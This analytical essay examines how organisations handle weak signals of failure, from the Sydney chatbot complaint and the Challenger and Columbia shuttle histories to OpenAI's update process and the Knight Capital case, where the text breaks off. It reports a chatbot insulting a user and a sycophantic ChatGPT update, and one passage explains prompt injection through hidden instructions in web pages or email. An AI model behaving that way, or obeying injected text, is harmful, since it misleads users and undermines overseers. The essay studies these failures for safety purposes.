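# What happens to early weak signals of AI model misbehavior inside organizations

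## What a weak signal is and how a warning travels through an organization

Organizations that run complicated systems often receive some evidence of a failure before it happens. The evidence usually also has an innocent explanation, and what happens to it depends on who sees it and whom they tell. A complaint to Microsoft in 2022 is a small example.

On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a company chatbot named Sydney had told him or her "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). The support agent did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing, Microsoft's search engine (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a new Bing chatbot, and journalists soon encountered the same belligerence. Mikhail Parakhin,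 the executive for advertising and web services, said that a year of testing had produced no such feedback, then conceded that his team had missed some cases. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had spent months trying to fix responses of this kind, so some staff apparently knew about a problem that Parakhin did not.

The forum post was a weak signal, meaning early evidence that points to a problem but also has plausible harmless explanations. The user could have invented or provoked the exchange, and Mollman had no way to confirm that it happened. Microsoft also said the Indian test ran on earlier models. The problem behind the post was model misbehavior, which is conduct by an AI system that its developer did not intend and would not accept, whatever the cause.

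The term "weak signal" comes from business strategy. Igor Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, asked why the oil crisis of the 1970s had caught so many large firms off guard. Most of these firms had modern forecasting and planning systems, which commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on lacking. Ansoff argued that a firm will be surprised if it waits for enough information to plan properly, but will know too little to plan well if it acts on vague information. He recommended a graduated response, in which the firm takes small steps early and commits more as the evidence improves.

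Some later writers include the outcome in the definition. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) defines a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor of change that will become a strong trend. By that definition, nobody can identify a weak signal until the trend has arrived. A definition that leaves the outcome open suits people who receive a warning, because they have to judge it before they know the outcome.

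The sociologist Barry Turner studied the same problem in disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found a common sequence. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate during an incubation period, while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event exposes the accumulated problems and the disaster begins, followed by rescue work and eventually a revision of the beliefs. Turner also analyzed 84 British government accident reports from an eleven-year period, according to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008). He found four broad reasons why events went unnoticed: wrong assumptions, the difficulty of handling information in complex situations, unnoticed violations of unclear or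 outdated rules, and a reluctance to fear the worst. Turner's category of wrong assumptions included the habit of disregarding complaints from outsiders, which is roughly what happened to the forum post.

Turner limited the incubation period to events that people failed to notice or misunderstood. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* quotes a passage in which he was more inclined to call the result an accident when the only cause was a bad response to a warning that people had recognized. His model is therefore less useful for cases where staff understood and reported a warning but a manager overruled it.

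### The five stages

A warning has to pass five stages before it changes anything: someone notices the evidence, interprets it as a possible problem, and reports it; a decision-maker weighs it; and someone acts. If each stage let through 80 percent of the warnings that reached it, no single stage would look especially bad, but only about a third of warnings would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Whether an organization notices a weak signal depends on where it looks. Ansoff called a firm's methods of collecting information its surveillance filter, as Ilmola and Kuusi explain. Many organizations watch measurements that have preset limits, which an odd remark on a support forum would not trigger. The London School of Economics's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) warns that many close calls, or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not), fall below those limits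 or outside them altogether.

How people interpret a signal depends on what they already believe, which Ansoff called the mentality filter. Choo's example is an FBI agent in Phoenix who wrote to colleagues on 10 July 2001 about an apparent effort by Osama bin Laden to send students to the United States for aviation training. American intelligence officials generally expected an attack overseas, so the memo did not fit. Neither it nor several other reports that summer led to action that could have averted the attacks of 11 September. Companies seem to treat news from their markets similarly. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies.

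Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, and posting on a support forum evidently did not do that at Microsoft. An organization can also refuse a report because of the route it took. After insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, engineers and managers asked three times for images of the damage. NASA's Mission Management Team cancelled all three requests, and the shuttle later broke up on re-entry. The team cancelled them partly because they had not come through the proper channels, but its members also doubted that foam could seriously threaten the shuttle and worried about the schedule. Choo's account of the case is therefore as much about how people weighed the evidence as about how they reported it.

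At the weighing stage, a decision-maker may discount a warning, giving it less weight than the evidence warrants. The drug company Merck did this with Vioxx, a treatment for arthritis pain. In a Merck trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on naproxen, a competing drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, and a trial against a placebo could have tested it, but Merck did not take up a call for more studies in 2001. When a later trial of Vioxx for another purpose did use a placebo, patients on Vioxx had twice the risk. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. Choo adds that Merck's chief scientist had told colleagues the risks "are clearly there". Ansoff called one source of such resistance the power filter, meaning that managers who would lose importance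 if a warning proved right tend to neglect or delay it.

Even when an organization accepts a warning, nobody may carry out the remedy. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings, a British bank, objected that Nick Leeson controlled both trading and the back office, which processes trades, at its Singapore futures business. Senior executives saw the report, and the bank regarded it as important. By February 1995, nobody had separated the two jobs, and $1 billion of unauthorized trading losses had bankrupted the bank.

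### False alarms and misses

An organization can err by acting on a warning when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by failing to act when something is (a miss). These cases all ended badly, but they are not enough to show that organizations should act on every warning.

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organization acts | Justified action | False alarm |
| The organization does not act | Miss | Justified restraint |

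Harmful and harmless situations produce overlapping evidence, so an organization that demands stronger evidence before acting will have fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. In an invented example, a company prepares 100 software updates, of which 10 are harmful. If it holds back every update that troubles even one tester, it stops 27 of the 90 harmless updates and misses 1 harmful one. If it waits until most testers object, it stops only 4 harmless updates but misses 5 harmful ones.

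Ilmola and Kuusi observe that widening an organization's filter for signals lets in more of those that later prove important, but also more noise. Better evidence can reduce both missed warnings and false alarms, as a placebo trial would have done for Vioxx, though it takes time to gather. Ansoff's graduated response limits the harm from a false alarm by using small, reversible steps. How much evidence an organization should demand depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. For the withdrawal of a software update, a simple formula can express this relationship.

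### How an AI company checks and releases an update

AI companies face this choice whenever they change a model that people already use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated its chatbot ChatGPT as of May 2025. Developers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one candidate model. Before users receive the candidate, it goes through offline evaluations, which use prepared tasks to test its personality and its ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also spend much time talking with the candidate and judging its behavior. OpenAI uses these spot checks, which it calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automated tests might miss.

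In May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured some kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

A candidate that passes goes to an A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with that of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. If the results are good, OpenAI rolls the new version out gradually. One update in April 2025 took two days to reach everyone.

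Staff then monitor usage and complaints, while on-call staff, who are assigned to respond to alerts at a given hour, deal with sudden faults. If the new version turns out badly, the company can return the system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. The rollback of the April update took OpenAI about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. As a quicker stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages.

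An offline evaluation gives a clear number, but only for behavior that someone thought to test. A/B tests measure whether users like a model, which they may do even if it serves them badly. Spot checks can reveal problems nobody expected, but the result is one person's impression, which colleagues can easily dismiss as a matter of taste. Monitoring covers every user, but only after the new version has reached them. A new kind of misbehavior is therefore likely to appear first as a tester's unease or scattered complaints, while the measured results still look fine.

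### Why old warnings look clearer than they were

Most evidence about lost warnings comes from investigations after a failure, when the outcome is already known. These investigations can be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

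The first experiment had six parts, each with 80 to 100 participants. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the information in the passage. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one part, the uninformed group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, and the group told it had happened gave it 57.2 percent.

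Students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.28 in the uninformed group and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the result changed which facts looked like signals, which is the finding that matters most for readers of accident reports.

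Asking people to ignore what they knew of the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students were told an outcome and tried to answer as if they had not known it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated what the others had foreseen by 8.7 points. Their position is close to that of an investigator judging a manager's decision.

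Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The size of the bias is less certain than it seemed from 24 out of 24, but its direction is a good reason to ask what else a warning could have meant at the time.

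Selection also distorts the record. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, pointed out that accident investigations examine only systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Suppose testers felt uneasy before 9 of 10 failed launches, which makes unease look like an excellent predictor. If they also felt uneasy before 300 of 1,000 successful launches, only 9 of the 309 uneasy launches failed, or about 3 percent. An investigator who sees only the failures cannot tell how often unease preceded a success. Investigations also miss warnings that people heeded in time, because those leave no disaster to investigate. A collection of famous cases therefore probably exaggerates how often organizations ignore good warnings.

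The complaint about Sydney survives through the same kind of selection. Mollman reports that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it in February 2023, after the new Bing had made headlines. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the thread. Nobody would have had a reason to look for a similar complaint about a product that went on to behave well.

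## The Challenger launch: how repeated damage came to count as acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in the joint had failed and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed. Inspectors had first seen damage to such a seal in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, and NASA flew 22 more missions before the accident.

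The commission, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, collected enough memos and testimony to show what most of the people involved knew from month to month. Its main explanation was bad decisions and poor communication by managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same archive and reached an explanation that focused less on individual managers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) described the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable.

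### A joint that opened instead of closing

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"). A similar pair sealed the nozzle joint. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch them.

The booster joint showed problems before the shuttle flew, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In a 1977 test, Thiokol used water to pressurize a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint should have tightened, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, disagreed.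 He wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and he drafted two further memos for his branch chief to sign. The commission found no reply to them.

The opening could pull the backup ring away from the metal just when it was needed to seal the joint. NASA nevertheless classified the joint in 1980 as having a working backup. After more tests, Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the backup was unreliable and moved the joint to "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required such systems to survive a failure, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup ring would work unless the parts fit together badly.

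### How the acceptable level of damage rose

Vaughan's history of the following years has a repeating cycle:

1. An anomaly appears, such as a burned ring.
2. Engineers analyze it and find a cause, which they fix or believe they understand.
3. Managers formally reclassify what remains as an acceptable risk.
4. The shuttle flies and comes back safely.
5. The new level of damage becomes the baseline against which people judge the next anomaly.

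Four flights moved the baseline most.

| Flight | Damage | Explanation at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on one primary ring | A hole in the putty let through a jet of hot gas | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Holes in the putty again | NASA accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
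| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary rings in both boosters, and heat damage to a backup ring | Record cold in Florida | NASA accepted that gas might leak past a primary ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that never sealed, with 0.171 inches of erosion, and 0.032 inches on its backup | A leak check too weak to reveal a bad ring | NASA kept flying with a stronger check |

The 0.090-inch limit shows how a number can make damage look controlled. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held pressure. The 0.005-inch difference became the "safety margin", and Marshall recorded that the erosion was no reason to hold up future launches. Later tests raised the tolerable damage to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed in testimony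 that nobody had originally expected any erosion and that the first signs of it were bad. By 1984, an eroded ring counted as evidence that the calculation was right, as long as the erosion stayed under the limit.

The calculation also depended on the primary ring sealing. The ring from flight 51-B had not sealed, and its erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the field joints. He answered that the leak check explained the failure. The nozzle joint had passed a check at 100 pounds per square inch because the putty could hold that much pressure even where a ring did not. At 200 pounds, air would blow through the putty and reveal a bad ring, and the field joints were already checked at that higher pressure.

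Both organizations knew that the stronger check blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 percent of flights when the check used 50 pounds of pressure, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. In the commission's flight table, field joints had damage on one of the first nine missions and on six of the next 15, after the pressure went up to 200 pounds. NASA preferred a visible, frequent problem to an undetected faulty ring, which was a defensible choice but also made burned rings a common sight.

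Because of flight 51-B, Mulloy imposed a formal "launch constraint" in July 1985. Under Marshall's rules, the problem then had to be resolved, or shown not to threaten the next flight, before a launch. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that they fell within past experience. On that reading, a constraint required a discussion before each flight but could not by itself stop one.

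In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, so Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a fix. When asked why, Brian Russell of Thiokol replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request, but staff had already marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. The O-ring constraint therefore did not come up in the readiness review for the launch five days later.

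### Why the damage did not look like an emergency

The table above leaves out the undamaged flights, which is one reason the pattern looks more obvious now than it did then. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, describes how the order in which information arrived made each decision seem sensible.

Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with little or none. After STS-2, inspectors found no damaged field joints on the next six flights whose boosters they recovered, so the engineers had reason to think they understood the problem. Vaughan calls other signals weak because their circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold before flight 51-C. Signals became routine when damage occurred so often that it seemed normal for the machine, as a burned nozzle ring did by 1985.

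Every shuttle mission also had anomalies on many parts. NASA stopped flying for problems that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Vaughan argues that it would not stop for ambiguous ones because it had to meet a launch schedule to keep its funding from Congress. She calls this the culture of production.

She argues that nobody higher up intervened because of "structural secrecy". By this she means that an organization's structure, and senior people's reliance on what others send them, can hide how serious a problem is even if nobody conceals anything. The readiness reviews after flight 51-C are the clearest example. Thiokol's analysis was 18 pages long when Mulloy presented it to Marshall's shuttle office, and it included the effect of cold. By the time it reached headquarters, it was one page that didn't mention temperature and called the risk acceptable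 partly because of "redundancy", although the joint had officially lacked a reliable backup for two years. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, later searched the anomaly reports Marshall had sent him and found none about O-ring erosion, because Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly.

The commission saw more personal fault in the same events. It was troubled by what appeared to be a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. Vaughan overstates the case in replying that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup, and the chief astronaut called it "the secret seal". But Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing in August 1985 that listed every earlier case of damage,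 and headquarters accepted their conclusion that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing contained enough information to require a fix before the next flight. At least some senior officials therefore had the evidence and still saw no reason to stop, which supports Vaughan.

Her account fits the years up to 1984 better than 1985, when some engineers no longer believed the problem was under control. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to his vice president on 31 July that a repeat of the 51-B failure in a field joint would make survival "a jump ball". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" and complained that the small team working on the seals faced constant delays. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked if he had voiced that concern, he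 answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### Do near misses make people less careful?

Part of Vaughan's account is that safe returns reassured people who should have found the damage alarming. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no reason to think the next is safe. Researchers can use experiments to separate this psychological effect from schedule pressure or hierarchy, which is hard to do with historical records.

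Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published such experiments in 2008, some with NASA staff as participants. In one, people evaluated the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants' ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the manager whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option than people who didn't.

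In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. They used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions afterwards. The effect weakened or reversed when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened.

Flight 51-B can be described as a case where the system worked because the backup ring held, or as one where a ring failed completely and gas started to burn the only other one. Boisjoly described it the second way, while the readiness review concentrated on the leak check. The experiments make it plausible that such framing affected decisions at NASA. However, they mostly test individuals reading short scenarios, and cannot show how much of the growing acceptance of damage came from psychology and how much from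 the organization.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. He called a meeting of Thiokol engineers in Utah. They were worried because the forecast was far below anything in their records, and the coldest previous launch, 51-C, had O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, asked for a teleconference with Marshall.

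The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference from testimony. The call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would take longer to move into place and seal the joint. If it took too long, the joint would already have opened and the backup might not seal either. Thiokol's bench tests supported this. A compressed ring stayed in contact with separating metal plates at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the jet-black soot behind the rings on flight 51-C. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

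Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past rings on flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one the night before a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

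Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other executives decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle office, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

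Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. At earlier reviews, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and his team could not do so. Boisjoly described the same shift. The evidence could not prove either side's case, because several earlier launches with damaged joints had ended safely and no test had shown that the whole joint would seal at the forecast temperature. With evidence like this, the outcome depends mostly on who has to prove their case. The launch went ahead because Thiokol could not show that the joint was dangerous, whereas under the usual rule its inability to show that the joint was safe would have delayed the launch.

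Mulloy's position had some basis. The 53°F limit was the lowest temperature at which NASA had flown, and nobody had identified a temperature at which the seals would stop working. He also had two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. But McDonald raised an objection that did not depend on the O-ring history. He understood that Thiokol had only qualified the motor for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was "asinine", since so much propellant would barely cool even if the outside of the rocket spent hours in extreme cold.

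The dispute did not go above Marshall's level. Reinartz had chosen not to tell Aldrich, and when he and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich that night, they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled and thought it belonged at his own level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that the matter was resolved. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

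### What the temperature record contained

The managers on the teleconference looked at the temperatures of the flights that had damaged O-rings but left out all the flights without damage. The temperatures they looked at ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so the damage seemed to have little to do with cold.

The commission put them back. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in their field joints, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. (One of the 20 lost its boosters at sea, so three of 19 is a fairer count.)

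| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 (16%) |

Judging from damaged flights alone has the same selection problem as accident investigations, because it leaves out the warm flights that had no damage.

The stronger leak check could explain some of the pattern, since all four cold launches came after NASA introduced it, but it probably does not explain all of it. Among the 15 flights that had the 200-pound check on their field joints, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones. If the six damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 15, the chance that they would include all four cold ones would be about 1 percent.

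A later statistical analysis tried to turn the record into a probability of disaster. The University of Waterloo uses its introduction to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) took the 23 earlier launches with usable data and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. Its basic form is:

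log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the probability of damage, T is the temperature, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. A negative b means damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They then estimated how often damage would lead to a complete failure of the joint. At 31°F (−1°C), the commission's figure for Challenger's joints, the estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 13 percent. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

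These figures are rough. The coldest flight in the data was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger, so the estimate assumes that the curve continues in the same way at temperatures where nobody had observations. The joint may have been even colder. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, Thiokol calculated after the accident that the aft field joint was at 16°F. But even at 60°F, the estimated chance of losing the crew was 2 percent, or one in 50, for each launch. Launching Challenger on a warmer day would have been safer, but the design would still have been unacceptable.

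The graphic designer Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a single graph of damage against temperature for every flight would have shown the danger clearly. Thiokol sent more than a dozen charts to the teleconference, but none of them plotted this. Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in 2002 that the criticism was unfair to the engineers, who did not have the temperatures for all the flights that night. They also said that Tufte had mixed up air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and had combined different kinds of damage in one score, although the engineers were worried about a particular kind.

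Boisjoly feared blow-by, in which gas escapes past a ring before it has sealed. Erosion can also happen when a jet of gas hits a ring that has already sealed, and this caused most of the damage in the temperature comparison. In the commission's flight table, only two flights had blow-by in a field joint, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. A graph of blow-by alone would have had one cold point and one warm point, and would not have been persuasive. This is why Boisjoly relied on the bench tests and on how black the soot was, and why the objection about flight 61-A hurt his case so much.

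Tufte was right that the complete record would have helped, since it showed cold was associated with damage in general. But his criticism focuses too narrowly on what a few engineers drew in a few hours. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever carefully analyzed temperature across all flights, although they had a year to do it after 51-C. A 1988 National Academies review used the pre-Challenger O-rings to illustrate trend analysis and risk assessment methods that NASA could apply to its other critical parts.

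### What recurred with Columbia

After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies so that staff could follow trends, let working engineers take part in every level of the readiness reviews, and brought astronauts into management. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents.

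Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had been hitting the vehicle for years, and each safe return made it look less dangerous. A few days after the Columbia accident, program manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had struck the shuttle and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. According to Vaughan, the investigation board traced both the Challenger and Columbia accidents to the same combination of treating anomalies as normal, pressure to keep launching, and structural secrecy.

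She gives several reasons why the reforms did not prevent this. The Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check. The commission also attributed schedule pressure to NASA's leaders and said little about the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions later undid some of the improvements. And it did not name the agency's culture as a cause, so NASA had no particular reason to change it.

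The board's conclusion does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer. The underlying facts are still hard to dismiss, particularly NASA's long history of accepting foam strikes. It is harder to say what NASA should have done about its other anomalies. It flew 87 missions between the two accidents, and all of them returned safely despite departures from expected performance. If NASA had grounded the fleet for every unexplained anomaly, it would hardly have flown. Accepting an anomaly after analysis is ordinary engineering. With the O-rings, this process went wrong when a result contradicted the analysis, as it did on flight 51-B, and the people responsible changed their explanation but still concluded that the damage was acceptable.

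### From rockets to software and AI

Vaughan's idea has spread well beyond spaceflight. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, applied it to software companies, drawing on anecdotes from his career as an engineer. He argues that practices that would shock an outsider become normal inside a company, and that new employees often object at first but then get used to them. Companies could easily collect evidence of such practices by writing down what surprises people in their first few weeks. But anecdotes cannot show how often these practices lead to serious failures, and many sloppy habits in software probably do little damage.

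In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger extended the argument to AI in his essay "The Normalization of Deviance in AI". His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or email, and the system follows them. Language models do not reliably resist this. Rehberger argued that companies were nevertheless letting models take consequential actions with less and less human checking because earlier uses had gone well, and that they were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in a comment on the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), and asked if anyone would care about the problem before it caused well-publicized economic harm.

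As with Challenger, a run of safe uses leads people to accept more risk from an AI system even though nobody has fixed the underlying weakness. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the cold that weakened the O-rings came by chance, while an attacker can look for the moment when a system has the most access and the least supervision. A year without an attack may only mean that nobody had yet found one worthwhile, so it is even weaker evidence of safety than a year of successful launches.

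It is less clear that the word "deviance" fits. Deviance implies a standard, and NASA had several in writing: the requirement that systems survive a failure, the definition of a launch constraint, and the design assumption that hot gas would not reach the rings. Each departure left a record, such as a waiver. A reasonable equivalent for prompt injection is the principle, long known to programmers, that software should not obey instructions from untrusted sources. A company that lets a model do so departs from established practice in its field, even if it has no rule about language models.

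Much other model misbehavior has no such standard. When a chatbot insults or flatters a user, its developer may never have decided how much of this to tolerate. Vaughan's definition helps somewhat because it doesn't require a broken rule. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes behavior that outsiders see as deviant becoming normal to insiders. But if outsiders' disapproval is enough, critics can apply the label to any decision that turned out badly, and no evidence could disprove the theory.

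A stricter test of whether an organization drifted from its standard is to ask what it would have said before the first incident. NASA's case clearly meets this test. In 1980 its engineers would have said that a burned O-ring was unacceptable, but by 1985 they kept launching shuttles even though O-rings had burned on earlier flights. An AI company's case meets the test only if there is evidence of what the company expected beforehand, such as a published description of how the model should behave, a test result that staff had predicted, or a promise that a person would approve certain actions. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that the company never set a standard than that it drifted from one.

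A missing standard can be just as dangerous. Challenger had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints, so on the night of 27 January Mulloy could argue that the engineers were asking for a new rule and had to justify it. This was one of his best arguments. OpenAI's measurements of deception in May 2025 had a similar gap. They did not normally block a launch, so the results could have become worse from one model to the next without anyone needing to sign a waiver. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before release, which behavior it expects and which would make it stop. Staff may later have good reasons to change the limit, or find that it was wrong, but they will be aware that they are changing it.

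## Knight Capital and Uber: warnings sent shortly before two automated systems failed

Thiokol's engineers at least got to argue with the people who could delay Challenger's launch. On 1 August 2012, computers at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 e-mails about a fault, and nobody acted on them. The fault later cost Knight more than $460 million. In March 2018, a manager at Uber sent senior executives a detailed warning about the company's self-driving cars, and five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

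Federal agencies investigated both failures, so the record does not depend only on what the companies chose to publish. The main source on Knight is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings. The main source on Uber is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes and does not decide who is legally liable.

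### Knight's incomplete update

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its systems, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

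Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Power Peg had also become dangerous while nobody was using it. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was full.

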